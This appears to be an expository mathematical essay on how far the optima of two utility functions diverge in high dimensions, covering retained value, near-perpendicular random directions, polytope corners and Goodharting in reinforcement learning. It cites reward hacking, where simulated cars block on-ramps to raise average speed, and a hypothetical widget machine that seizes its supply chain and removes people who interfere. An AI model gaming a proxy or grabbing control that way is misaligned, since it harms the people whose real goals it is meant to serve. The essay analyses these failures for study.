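# Geometry of utility functions in high dimensions and where their optima fall

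## How to tell whether two utility functions agree at their maxima

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what a person or firm prefers, and engineers use them to specify a machine's goal. Two utility functions can rank the same outcomes differently. This matters when one person picks the outcome that is best by one function and someone whose preferences match the other has to live with it. How bad the result is for the second person depends on whether that outcome is also the best by their function and, if not, how good it still is. The question is geometrical because outcomes differ in many respects at once, so each outcome is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each utility function gives every point a height.

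Much of the interest in the question goes back to Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". The general claim is that a world optimised for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless when judged by the right ones.

### Outcomes, limits and scores

An outcome can be described by a list of n numbers, called its features, one for each way outcomes differ that matters to anyone involved. The list is a point in an n-dimensional outcome space. Limited money, limited time and the laws of physics put most of these points out of reach, and the rest form the feasible set.

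In an example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a content recommendation service and score each of its states on four dimensions: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The points (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) are feasible, but (6, 6, 6, 6) is not, because its squares add up to 144. The utility function is the sum of the four scores, and its optimum within this limit is (5, 5, 5, 5), where it equals 20. An optimum depends on both the utility function and the feasible set, so changing either can move it.

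Throughout, u is the utility function that someone maximises, and v is the one used to judge the result. When people maximise u only because v is hard to measure or write down, u is a proxy for v.

Where a utility function reaches its maximum depends on its form, not on its scale or zero point. Multiplying u by 1,000 or adding 7 to it everywhere leaves the same outcome ranked highest, just as the hottest day of the year is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make the same point about reward functions, the scores that a machine learns to collect in reinforcement learning. They note that a constant shift or a positive scale factor leaves the best ways of acting unchanged.

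This rules out the most obvious way of comparing two utility functions, which is to subtract one from the other and measure the difference. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this can mislead in both directions. A function and a thousandfold copy of it are far apart numerically, yet they rank everything identically. Multiplying a function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost equal numerically but rank everything in opposite orders. A usable measure of agreement must give the same result whatever the units and zero points of u and v.

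The test also needs a baseline, because calling an outcome good by v means comparing it with other outcomes. The natural comparison is with the outcomes that would occur if nobody maximised anything. A reference distribution states how probable each of those outcomes is. It might give every feasible outcome the same probability, or it might be based on how ordinary drivers or shoppers behave. The choice affects every average and correlation below, so it has to be explicit.

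### Measures of agreement

The strictest test is whether u and v have the same optimum. This is easy to state but rather brittle. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a machine that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the machine can reach A, it goes there, and anyone watching only its behaviour will find nothing wrong. If A is removed from the feasible set, the machine goes to C, the user's least favourite. The test is also crude when the optima differ, since it counts a near miss and a catastrophe as the same failure.

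One can instead measure the distance between the two optima in outcome space. For numerical features this is usually the straight-line distance, and for yes-or-no features it is the number of features that differ. The distance depends on the units chosen, such as metres or centimetres, and it may not reflect how much the difference matters. For example, a combination lock stays shut even if only one digit is off by one.

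Retained value measures the loss itself:

retained value = (v at u's optimum − average of v) / (maximum of v − average of v)

The averages are over the reference distribution. A retained value of 1 means that maximising u gave the best possible result by v. A value of 0 means the result is no better than the average random outcome, and a negative value means it is worse. Changing the scale or zero point of v does not change the fraction. The fraction is undefined if v is the same everywhere, but then maximising u cannot lower v.

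Typical correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of u and v over outcomes drawn from the reference distribution. It is 1 if v rises linearly with u, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and −1 if v falls linearly as u rises. Gleave and colleagues prove that it also does not depend on scale or zero point. People often have good evidence about ρ because they have seen ordinary outcomes, but the optimum is a single outcome and usually an unusual one.

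### Six flats

Suppose a tenant cares equally about size and quiet, but their letting agent looks for the largest of the six flats available. Quiet is 0 for an ordinary street, positive for a quieter one and negative for a noisier one.

| Flat | Size | Quiet | u (size) | v (size + quiet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Studio | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Courtyard | 7 | +3 | 7 | 10 |
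| Terrace | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| High Street | 9 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent takes the High Street flat, where u is highest. The tenant would have taken the Courtyard flat, so the optima are different points. They differ by 2 in size and by 6 in quiet, so the distance between them is √(4 + 36), or about 6.3.

For the other two quantities, assume the reference distribution gives each flat the same probability. The average of v is then 30/6 = 5, and the retained value is (6 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.2. This means the tenant's flat improves on a random pick by a fifth as much as the best flat would.

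Multiplying each flat's deviation from the average of u (also 5) by its deviation from the average of v, then adding the products, gives 52. The squared deviations add up to 58 for u and 64 for v, so ρ = 52/√(58 × 64), or about 0.85. Most people would call that a strong correlation, and a tenant who checked the agent's taste against a few random flats would have been satisfied.

Both numbers are right. The correlation across all six flats comes mostly from the gap between the three small flats and the three large ones, since u and v both favor the large flats. The agent's search ends among the large flats, where u is 7, 8 and 9 while v is 10, 8 and 6, a correlation of exactly −1.

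The reference distribution can make the two utility functions appear to agree even more closely. If flats like the one on the High Street had never come up before, and the tenant judged the agent on only the other five, ρ would be 0.96. The agent would still take the High Street flat as soon as it came on the market.

Distance can also be a poor guide to value in this small market. A seventh flat with size 2 and quiet +8 would be 7.1 from the Courtyard, farther than the High Street is, but the tenant would like it exactly as much as the Courtyard. Retained value also depends on who chooses and who judges. If the tenant chose and the agent judged, the Courtyard would score 7 on u, where the average is 5 and the maximum is 9, so the retained value would be 0.5.

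Skalse and colleagues use a measure closely related to retained value. They divide the loss, here 10 − 6 = 4, by the whole range of v from worst to best, here 9, which gives 0.44. This suits their aim of finding guarantees that cover any pair of policies, good or bad. When judging an optimum, though, one catastrophic outcome widens the range and makes every other loss look small, even if the catastrophe would almost never occur. Measuring from the average avoids most of this problem, as long as the reference distribution gives the catastrophe little weight.

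Simulations have produced results much worse than the tenant's. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates positively with the true reward over the situations that some baseline behaviour visits (ρ > 0), but maximising the proxy leaves less true reward than the baseline did (retained value < 0).

One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal human driving, the two rise together. A system trained to maximise average speed had its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps did not move. In thousands, the true reward was −2.28 under the human-like baseline and −57.38 after training on speed. Training directly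 on commuting time reached −0.93. If we use −0.93 as the maximum, the retained value is (−57.38 + 2.28)/(−0.93 + 2.28), or about −41. The same calculation for their pandemic simulator, where the proxy leaves out the political damage from some decisions, gives about −1.8.

The size of the −41 figure needs careful interpretation because ordinary driving was already close to the best the simulator allowed, which makes the denominator small and any serious loss look enormous. The maximum is also only estimated, using the best result that one training method found, but neither problem changes the negative sign.

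### Two functions with nothing in common

*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (Dingle, 2022) calculates how likely two random utility functions, u and v, are to agree at their maxima by chance, given a finite set of N outcomes and no ties in either function. Suppose v's N different values are shuffled and dealt one to each outcome, without regard to u. The outcome where u is highest is equally likely to get any of these values, so its chance of getting the largest is 1/N, or one in six for six flats.

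The number of feasible outcomes, N, grows very fast with the number of features. If an outcome consists of n yes-or-no features and every combination is feasible, N is 2 to the power n. Twenty features give about a million outcomes. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30, and the chance that two unrelated functions share an optimum falls to about 8 × 10^−31.

That tiny number is the chance of an exact match, so it makes the situation sound worse than it is. Dingle also gives the chance that u's optimum is among the r best outcomes by v, which is r/N. The chance of landing in v's top one per cent is therefore one per cent, whether there are twenty features or a hundred. The other measures follow because maximising an unrelated u amounts, by the standard of v, to picking an outcome at random. The expected value of v at u's optimum is the average of v over all outcomes, so the expected retained value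 is 0 when the reference distribution makes every outcome equally likely. The expected ρ is also 0. With a hundred yes-or-no features, the two optima will differ on about fifty.

Whether a random outcome is worthless depends on v. If most outcomes are tolerable, so is the average one. If v is close to zero nearly everywhere and high in a few places, the average outcome is nearly worthless, and a retained value of 0 is as bad as Yudkowsky's phrase suggests.

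Dingle also argues that a shared optimum is far more likely when both functions have short descriptions. Even without that correction, the shuffled pack is a poor model of slightly wrong values, because a slightly wrong u resembles v over most of what people have seen, as the agent's taste resembled the tenant's. The 1/N result does not apply to such related functions. In the flats example, the correlation was 0.85 and the retained value was 0.2. If the High Street flat had scored −4 for quiet instead of −3, the retained value would have dropped to 0.03 and the correlation only to 0.80. We still need to know how related functions behave at their maxima, and which facts about the functions and the feasible set determine how much value is retained.

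## Why random directions are almost perpendicular in high dimensions

The easiest utility functions to compare are linear ones, which multiply each feature of an outcome by a fixed weight and add up the results:

u(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ... + aₙxₙ

v(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ... + bₙxₙ

A positive weight means that more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means that less is better. The n weights of u form a vector a, which is an arrow in n-dimensional space, and the weights of v form another arrow, b. Since scale does not affect rankings, only the direction of an arrow matters, not its length. Comparing two linear utility functions therefore comes down to the angle between their arrows, or its cosine:

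cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the flats example, the tenant's weights for size and quiet were (1, 1) and the agent's were (1, 0), so the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the angle is 45 degrees.

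### The cosine of two random directions

Suppose u and v are independent, and each is equally likely to point in any direction. One can produce such a vector by drawing each weight independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0 and dividing the result by its length.

Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, derives the typical size of the cosine from symmetry alone. If both arrows have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is a₁b₁ + ... + aₙbₙ. Rotating both arrows together does not change this angle, so we can rotate them until b points along the first axis. Then b is (1, 0, ..., 0), and the cosine is a₁.

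The arrow a is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the mean of a₁ is 0. Because a has length 1, the squares of its n weights add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square has the same average, 1/n. The cosine, a₁, therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

The blog post *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* (2023) uses a globe to illustrate this. If b points to the north pole, the directions perpendicular to it point to the equator. On a high-dimensional globe, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a random direction a will almost certainly point there.

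Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle θ between two random directions as proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻², where n is the number of features. With two features, every angle is equally likely. With a hundred, the power is 98, so the density is negligible unless sin θ is very close to 1. An angle of 60 degrees, for example, has less than a millionth of the density of a right angle.

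A short argument by the mathematician Keith Ball, in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997), bounds the chance of a large cosine. The cosine is at least ε when a lands in a cap of the sphere around b. The cone that joins this cap to the centre fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²). Volume grows with the nth power of the radius, so the cone fills at most (1 − ε²)^(n/2) of the full ball, and this is never more than exp(−nε²/2). The picture works for ε up to about 0.71, though the bound itself holds all the way to 1. Adding the opposite cap, for cosines of −ε or less, gives

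P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

| Features | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance of a cosine beyond ±0.3 | Bound on that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0023 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | below 10^−200 | 7 × 10^−196 |

With three features, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. With 100, it is about ten times the true value, and with 10,000 the difference no longer matters. About two thirds of random pairs are within 6 degrees of a right angle with 100 features, and within 0.6 degrees with 10,000.

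In high dimensions, the cosines between random directions are nearly all close to 0. The blog post's simulation drew 1,000 pairs of directions in 100 dimensions and found an average cosine of 0.00043. The average would have been close to 0 even in three dimensions, because positive and negative cosines cancel, so the range that holds nearly all pairs is a better check. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates this range for 768 dimensions, where more than 99.7 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108.

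A high-dimensional space can also hold a great many unrelated utility functions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) notes that a space of n dimensions holds at most n directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more that are only nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 features, adding up the bound above over all pairs shows that some 70 billion directions can coexist with every pairwise cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, enough to give every person alive eight utility functions.

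### On a ball, going to the extreme changes nothing

An angle between two utility functions is not yet a loss. That depends on the feasible set, and the simplest case is a ball, where the squares of the features can add up to at most 1. (The recommendation service in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example had a limit of this kind.)

A linear function on a ball is largest at the point farthest from the center in the direction of its weights. If a and b have length 1, the optimum of u is therefore a, and the optimum of v is b. Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, use this fact about linear functions to test random search on a problem with a known answer.

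The retained value follows at once. At the point a, v equals a₁b₁ + ... + aₙbₙ, which is the cosine. At its own optimum, v equals 1. Its average over the ball is 0, because for every feasible outcome the opposite outcome is feasible too. So

retained value = (cosine − 0) / (1 − 0) = cosine

If outcomes are spread evenly over the ball, the correlation ρ between u and v equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the typical correlation is the same as the typical cosine. All features then have equal variance and no correlation with each other, so the covariance of u and v is that variance times the cosine. Dividing by the two standard deviations cancels the variance.

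Suppose the recommendation service's four scores can also be negative, so that the feasible set is a whole ball of radius 10, and suppose u counts only advertising revenue and engagement. The cosine between the direction of u, (1, 1, 0, 0), and that of the sum of all four scores, (1, 1, 1, 1), is 0.71. The optimum of u is about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the four scores sum to 14.1 out of a possible 20. Leaving out two of the scores therefore loses 29 per cent of the achievable total, the same loss that the correlation over ordinary outcomes would have suggested.

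This is why the ball makes a good baseline. In the flats example, u and v were also linear, yet a correlation of 0.85 went with a retained value of only 0.2. That gap came from the particular flats on offer. In general, any such gap between linear functions must come from the shape of the feasible set (a set with corners, for example) or from a reference distribution that does not match that set.

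Two linear functions have the same optimum on the unit ball only if their directions are identical, which has probability zero for random directions. The distance between their optima is √(2 − 2 × cosine), which is about 1.41 for perpendicular functions and at most 2. When the cosine is 0.99, the optima are still 0.14 apart, but the optimum of one function achieves 99 per cent of the other's maximum value.

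If u is random and there are 100 features, the retained value has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A feasible outcome picked at random from the ball scores about as well on v, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.099. The optimum of u scores below average on v half the time, but only slightly. With 10,000 features, its score on v almost never falls more than 3 per cent of the way from the average to the worst outcome.

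Maximising a random u achieves almost none of the possible gain in v, and random search is a very poor way to recover the rest. Polyak and Shcherbakov calculate that, with just ten features, it takes about 8.9 million random draws to come within 5 per cent of the maximum of a linear function on a ball with 95 per cent confidence. For the same reason, even a modest cosine is far better than chance. At 10,000 features, maximising a u whose cosine with v is 0.3 gives an outcome about 30 standard deviations better than the average one, although it still misses 70 per cent of the possible gain.

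### Shared signs

The exact shape of the distribution from which the weights are drawn matters little. *Axis Tour* (2024) shows that the cosine between two random directions approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n whenever the weights are independent with mean zero and finite variance, and no single feature dominates the sum.

Two random vectors can be nearly perpendicular even when all their weights have the same size. The University of Washington's *521 lecture 7* builds such vectors by choosing the sign of each weight with a fair coin flip. The cosine of two of these vectors is the share of features on which their signs agree minus the share on which they disagree. With 10,000 features, both shares will be close to a half, so the cosine will be close to zero.

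The opposite case turns out very differently. Suppose the sizes are random and independent, but every weight is positive, so that u and v agree about what is good and disagree only about how much each thing matters. Every product aᵢbᵢ is then positive and nothing cancels. For large n, the sum of the products is close to n × (mean weight)², while the squared length of each vector is close to n × (mean squared weight). Dividing gives

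cosine → (mean weight)² / (mean squared weight)

This limit does not shrink as features are added. It is 3/4 for weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/2 for exponentially distributed weights, and 2/π, or about 0.64, for half-normal weights (the absolute values of normally distributed weights). The blog post's simulation gave 0.639 for half-normal weights in 100 dimensions, an angle of about 50 degrees. On a ball, maximising such a u would achieve nearly two thirds of the maximum value of v, even if the weights of u matched those of v only in sign.

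Recoding a feature, such as replacing "noise" with "quiet", flips the sign of its weight in both functions, so the product of the two weights stays the same. The sign of that product depends on whether the two functions agree about which direction of the feature is better.

If the signs of u and v match with probability p, independently of the sizes, the limit above is multiplied by 2p − 1. With half-normal weights, the cosine is about 0.32 when three quarters of the signs match and about 0.51 when nine in ten match. The cosine falls towards zero as the number of features grows only if p = 1/2.

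Two utility functions with only positive weights can still be nearly perpendicular if each puts almost all its weight on a few features and those features differ. If one person cares only about size and another only about quiet, their utility functions have a cosine of 0, though neither person dislikes anything. Very unequal weights produce this by chance. If the logarithm of each weight is normally distributed with standard deviation 2, the cosine approaches 0.018 as the number of features grows. But when both functions put substantial weight on many of the same features, they are nearly perpendicular only if the signs of their weights are unrelated, not just the sizes. Whether the signs are unrelated in people's actual values is an empirical question.

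### Features that vary unequally or together

A list of n = 10,000 features may describe far fewer than 10,000 independent ways for outcomes to differ. A feature that never changes has no effect on any ranking, however large its weight, and 250 measurements of the same traffic jam are largely redundant.

The covariance matrix Σ records this. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries hold the covariance of each pair. Over outcomes with this covariance, the typical correlation of two linear functions is

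ρ = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where aᵀΣb stands for the sum of aᵢΣᵢⱼbⱼ over all pairs of features. If the weights are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared numerator averages tr(Σ²), the sum of the squares of all entries of Σ. The quantities under the root each average tr(Σ), the sum of the variances. The mean of ρ² is therefore roughly tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)². For n equal and uncorrelated features it was 1/n, so the number that takes the place of n is

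effective dimension = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) derives the same expression for a problem in quantum computing. Neuroscientists also use it and call it the "participation ratio". *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank, the number of independent directions. A hundred uncorrelated features with variance 1 have an effective dimension of 100. If the variance of one feature drops to 0.5, the rank is still 100 but the effective dimension falls to 99.75.

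A larger example is a city described by 10,000 measurements in 40 groups of 250, such as traffic, housing and air quality. Every measurement has variance 1, any two in the same group have a correlation of 0.9, and measurements in different groups are uncorrelated. The variances add up to 10,000. The squares of the entries in each row of Σ add up to 1 + 249 × 0.81, or 202.69, so the total over all rows is 2,026,900. The effective dimension is 10,000² / 2,026,900, or about 49.

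The reason is easiest to see if the correlation within groups is perfect. Then the 250 weights in each group, such as traffic or housing, add up to one net weight, and comparing u with v means comparing 40 net weights.

With an effective dimension of 49, the correlation ρ between two random utility functions over the city has a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.01. The chance that it lies beyond ±0.3 is about one in thirty, whereas the nominal number of features would have put that chance below 10^−200. If the feasible set is stretched from a ball into an ellipsoid with the same proportions as the variation, the retained value still equals ρ, but neither equals the cosine of the angle between the raw weight vectors.

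The formula is an approximation that works best when no single direction of variation dominates. Suppose every pair of the 10,000 measurements had a correlation of 0.2, as they might if everything in the city rose and fell a little with the economy. The effective dimension would be 25, which suggests a standard deviation of 0.2 for ρ, but a direct calculation gives about 0.16. Either figure is more than ten times what 10,000 independent features would produce. The mean of ρ is still 0, so a low effective dimension raises the chances of substantial agreement and substantial opposition between random functions equally.

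## Why optima lie at corners, and when two utility functions choose the same corner

Most real limits have flat sides. A budget, a number of working hours or the capacity of a road caps a weighted sum of features, and each cap forms a flat boundary in outcome space. A bounded region enclosed by such boundaries is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces, straight edges and corners. On a polytope, unlike on a ball, changing the direction of a linear function's weight vector usually leaves the optimum exactly where it was and occasionally moves it a long way.

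### A linear function peaks at a corner

The proof takes three steps.

1. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, with shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The midpoint of an edge is half of one end and half of the other, and the centre of a triangle is a third of each corner.
2. The value of a linear function at an average of points is the same average of its values at those points. If x is made up of the corners p₁, ..., pₖ in shares t₁, ..., tₖ, then u(x) = t₁u(p₁) + ... + tₖu(pₖ).
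3. An average cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it, so u(x) is never higher than the value of u at the best corner.

The theorem allows ties. If two neighbouring corners are equally good and no other corner is better, every point on the edge between them is optimal too. But almost any small change in the weights breaks the tie, and if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of a tie is zero.

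The same reasoning applies to the six flats from the earlier example. If the agent may also draw lots between flats, every weighted average of them becomes feasible, and the feasible set is a triangle with the Basement, the Courtyard and the High Street flat as its corners. The Attic and the Studio lie inside the triangle, so an agent with linear preferences would pick one of them only if it were indifferent between all six flats. The Terrace lies halfway between the Courtyard and the High Street flat, so a linear function can rank it level with those two but never above both.

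The proof also works for convex functions, whose graphs bend upwards like that of x², because the third step requires only that the value at an average be at most the average of the values. Bauer's maximum principle extends the result to feasible sets with curved sides. A continuous convex function on a closed, bounded convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, a point that does not lie between two others in the set.

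### Curved limits and interior peaks

Every point on the surface of a ball is an extreme point. Bauer's principle still holds, but it implies only that the optimum is somewhere on the surface. As the weights change direction, the optimum moves continuously across the surface with them.

A regular polygon with 360 sides falls between a square and a disc. Each corner is optimal for a one-degree range of directions, so the optimum moves in small jumps, almost as it would on a disc. On a square, the optimum stays at one corner as the weights turn from 1 degree to 89 degrees, then moves the whole length of a side as they turn from 89 to 91.

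The theorem fails for a function with a peak inside the feasible set. If a factory's owner wants exactly 15 widgets and the utility of making w widgets is −(w − 15)², the best output is 15, no matter how far the limits on output are from 15. If the target changes to 16, the optimum also moves by one.

Uncertainty brings the corners back, though. Someone who cannot fix the outcome exactly chooses between probability distributions over outcomes, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities, whatever the shape of the utility function. The blog post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* works out what this means for the widget factory. The expected utility is

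−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)²

A machine that already makes 15 widgets on average can still gain utility by making its output less variable, and the optimum has zero variance. The post's worry is that the machine would build spare capacity, take over its supply chain and remove anyone who might interfere. Under the formula, though, a machine whose variance is already 0.01 can gain only another 0.01 of utility, and even a small penalty on the extra control would outweigh that. A machine with no such penalty in its utility function would still pursue the gain.

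### Edge instantiation

In AI alignment (the problem of giving machines goals that match what people want), this idea is called edge instantiation. In the article of that name, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes that for most utility functions people might try to write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space that looks like a "weird extreme" to humans. One of his examples is Bill Hibbard's suggestion to give AIs the goal of making people smile and train them on pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that the maximum would be a universe filled with molecule-sized smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them.

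Russell (2014) made a similar point in *Of myths and moonshine*, that an optimiser will often set features its objective leaves out to extreme values. This happens when the omitted features compete with the rewarded ones for the same resources.

Yudkowsky also argues that prohibiting one bad extreme tends to produce another. In his example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to do the moving. For linear functions, a prohibition can be pictured as a straight cut that removes one corner of a square and leaves two new ones. If the removed corner was the only optimum, the best remaining point is on the cut, usually at one of the two new corners.

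A machine whose utility function assigns 1 to having at least four buckets of water in the cauldron, with no extra utility for more, can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by refilling the cauldron again and again. As in the widget factory, the utility function is flat or peaked over outcomes, but expected utility is linear in probabilities.

The corner theorem supports only part of this. It explains why optima are extreme, and in high dimensions they are very extreme. If 100 features can each range from −1 to 1, and the weights are random draws from a normal distribution centred on 0, the best outcome scores about 14 standard deviations above the average one. Someone looking at random outcomes would never see one like it. But v's optimum is just as extreme as u's. The tenant's favourite flat was a corner too, and an outcome that is ideal by human values might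 also look strange to someone who had seen only ordinary ones. So strangeness by itself is weak evidence of a loss. The loss depends on whether u and v pick the same corner and, if they don't, on how v ranks the corner that u picks.

### Normal cones

The normal cone of a corner is the set of weight vectors for which that corner is the best point. Two linear functions share an optimum at a corner exactly when both weight vectors lie in its cone. Together, the cones of all the corners cover every direction, and they overlap only along their boundaries, where corners tie.

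If the weights on size and quiet are w₁ and w₂, with w₁ positive, the Courtyard flat scores 7w₁ + 3w₂ and the High Street flat scores 9w₁ − 3w₂. The Courtyard is therefore better when w₂ is more than a third of w₁. This boundary is 18.4 degrees from the direction that puts all the weight on size. The tenant's weights are equal, which puts them at 45 degrees, and the agent's are at 0.

If the agent had given quiet 0.30 times the weight of size, he would still have taken the High Street flat. At 0.34 he would have taken the Courtyard, and the retained value would have risen from 0.2 to 1 with no other change in his taste. Matching the tenant's weights exactly would have made no further difference.

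The chance that a random direction picks a given corner equals the share of all directions in that corner's cone. In a polygon, a cone's angle is 180 degrees minus the angle of the corner, so sharp corners are optimal for more directions than blunt ones. The Courtyard's cone spans 98 degrees, or 27 per cent of the circle. The High Street flat's cone covers 36 per cent, and the Basement's covers 37 per cent, mostly directions that represent a dislike of space.

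Two independent random directions pick the same corner with a probability equal to the sum of the squared shares, here 0.34. If all N corners had equal cones it would be 1/N, the result for two shuffled rankings of N outcomes. Unequal cones always raise it. (A single budget that must all go on some mix of n uses gives a polytope with n corners, each of which puts the whole budget into one use, so the problem reduces to choosing the best of n options.)

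### The same corner of a cube

For a cube, we can calculate how often two related functions choose the same corner. Suppose each of n features can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the others are, which gives a cube with 2ⁿ corners. A linear function is highest when every feature with a positive weight is at 1 and every feature with a negative weight is at −1. Each corner's normal cone therefore consists of all weight vectors with one pattern of signs, and all the cones are equally large.

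We now draw each feature's two weights, aᵢ for u and bᵢ for v, independently of the other features, from normal distributions with mean 0, equal variance and correlation ρ. As on the ball, the typical correlation between u and v over evenly spread outcomes equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. With many features, both are close to ρ, so we can use ρ for either.

The two functions choose the same corner only if the signs of their weights match on every feature. To find the chance for a single feature, write

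bᵢ = ρaᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) cᵢ

where cᵢ is an independent normal variable with the same variance as aᵢ. Plot aᵢ and cᵢ as a point in the plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The sign of aᵢ changes across one line through the origin, and the sign of bᵢ changes across another, at an angle of arccos(ρ) to the first. The signs differ in two opposite wedges between these lines, which together cover a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Hence

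chance of the same corner = (1 − arccos(ρ)/π)ⁿ

The expected retained value hardly depends on n. The average of v over the cube is 0, and its maximum is the sum of the |bᵢ|. At u's optimum, each feature contributes bᵢ times the sign of aᵢ to v. The part of bᵢ that comes from cᵢ averages to zero, so the average contribution is ρ times the average of |aᵢ|. Since |aᵢ| and |bᵢ| have the same average, the value of v at u's optimum is close to ρ times its maximum when there are many features.

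| ρ | Features with opposite signs, out of 100 | Chance of the same corner | Average retained value | Standard deviation of the retained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.4 | 24% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 4.5 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 2 in 10 million | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 2 × 10^−18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0 | 0.13 |

Two utility functions of 100 features with a correlation of 0.9 almost never share an optimum, yet maximising one still achieves about 90 per cent of the other's maximum. Their optima typically differ on 14 features, which puts them 7.6 apart in a cube whose longest diagonal is 20. To have an even chance of sharing a corner, the functions would need a correlation of about 0.9998, or 0.99999998 with 10,000 features.

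Little value is lost because the disagreements fall mostly on features with small weights. Two correlated weights have opposite signs mainly when both are near zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the signs differ on about 14 per cent of the features, but those features account for only about 5 per cent of v's total weight.

A similar contrast holds for any bounded feasible set. Scale both weight vectors to length 1, and let p be u's optimum and q be v's. Since u is at least as high at p as at q,

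v(q) − v(p) ≤ (length of b − a) × (distance from p to q)

As the weights of u approach those of v, the loss must therefore shrink to zero, even if the optimum jumps to a distant corner along the way. When it jumps, the two corners have equal utility under u, so they have nearly equal utility under v if the two functions are almost the same.

The inequality gives a weak guarantee in high dimensions. For the cube with 100 features and a cosine of 0.99, it allows a loss of about 35 per cent of the maximum, while the average loss is 1 per cent.

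Some cases are much worse than the averages suggest. Suppose v gives one feature a weight of 10 and each of 99 others a weight of 1, while u gives the first feature a weight of 10 and each of the others −0.01. The cosine is 0.70, and on a ball the retained value would also be 0.70. On the cube, u's optimum sets all 99 of the other features to −1, where v equals 10 − 99 = −89 out of a possible 109, so the retained value is −0.82. A tiny weight barely moves the optimum on a ball, but on a cube its sign sets the feature to 1 or −1, just as a large weight's sign would. Independent random errors rarely do so much damage, because the weights whose signs they flip tend to be small in v as well. The damage is severe when u gives tiny weights of the wrong sign to many features that v values.

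### Policies as points of a polytope

The cube shows only where the optimum is. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study the whole path to it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use "Goodharting" to mean that maximising a proxy reward (here, u) first raises the true reward (here, v) and then lowers it.

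The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step a machine is in one of finitely many states and takes one of finitely many actions. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The machine collects a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

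As a function of the policy, the total reward is complicated, since each action changes which states come later. It becomes linear if one describes a policy by how often it does things. The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for every pair of state and action, the expected number of times that the pair occurs, with an occurrence at step t counted as γᵗ. The total expected reward is then

sum over all pairs of occupancy(s, a) × R(s, a)

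The occupancies are the features of an outcome, and the rewards are the weights on those features. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same description and shows that the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope.

The corners of this polytope correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. By the corner theorem, one of these is always optimal. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and the polytope is a polygon. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million, and the polytope has 30 dimensions.

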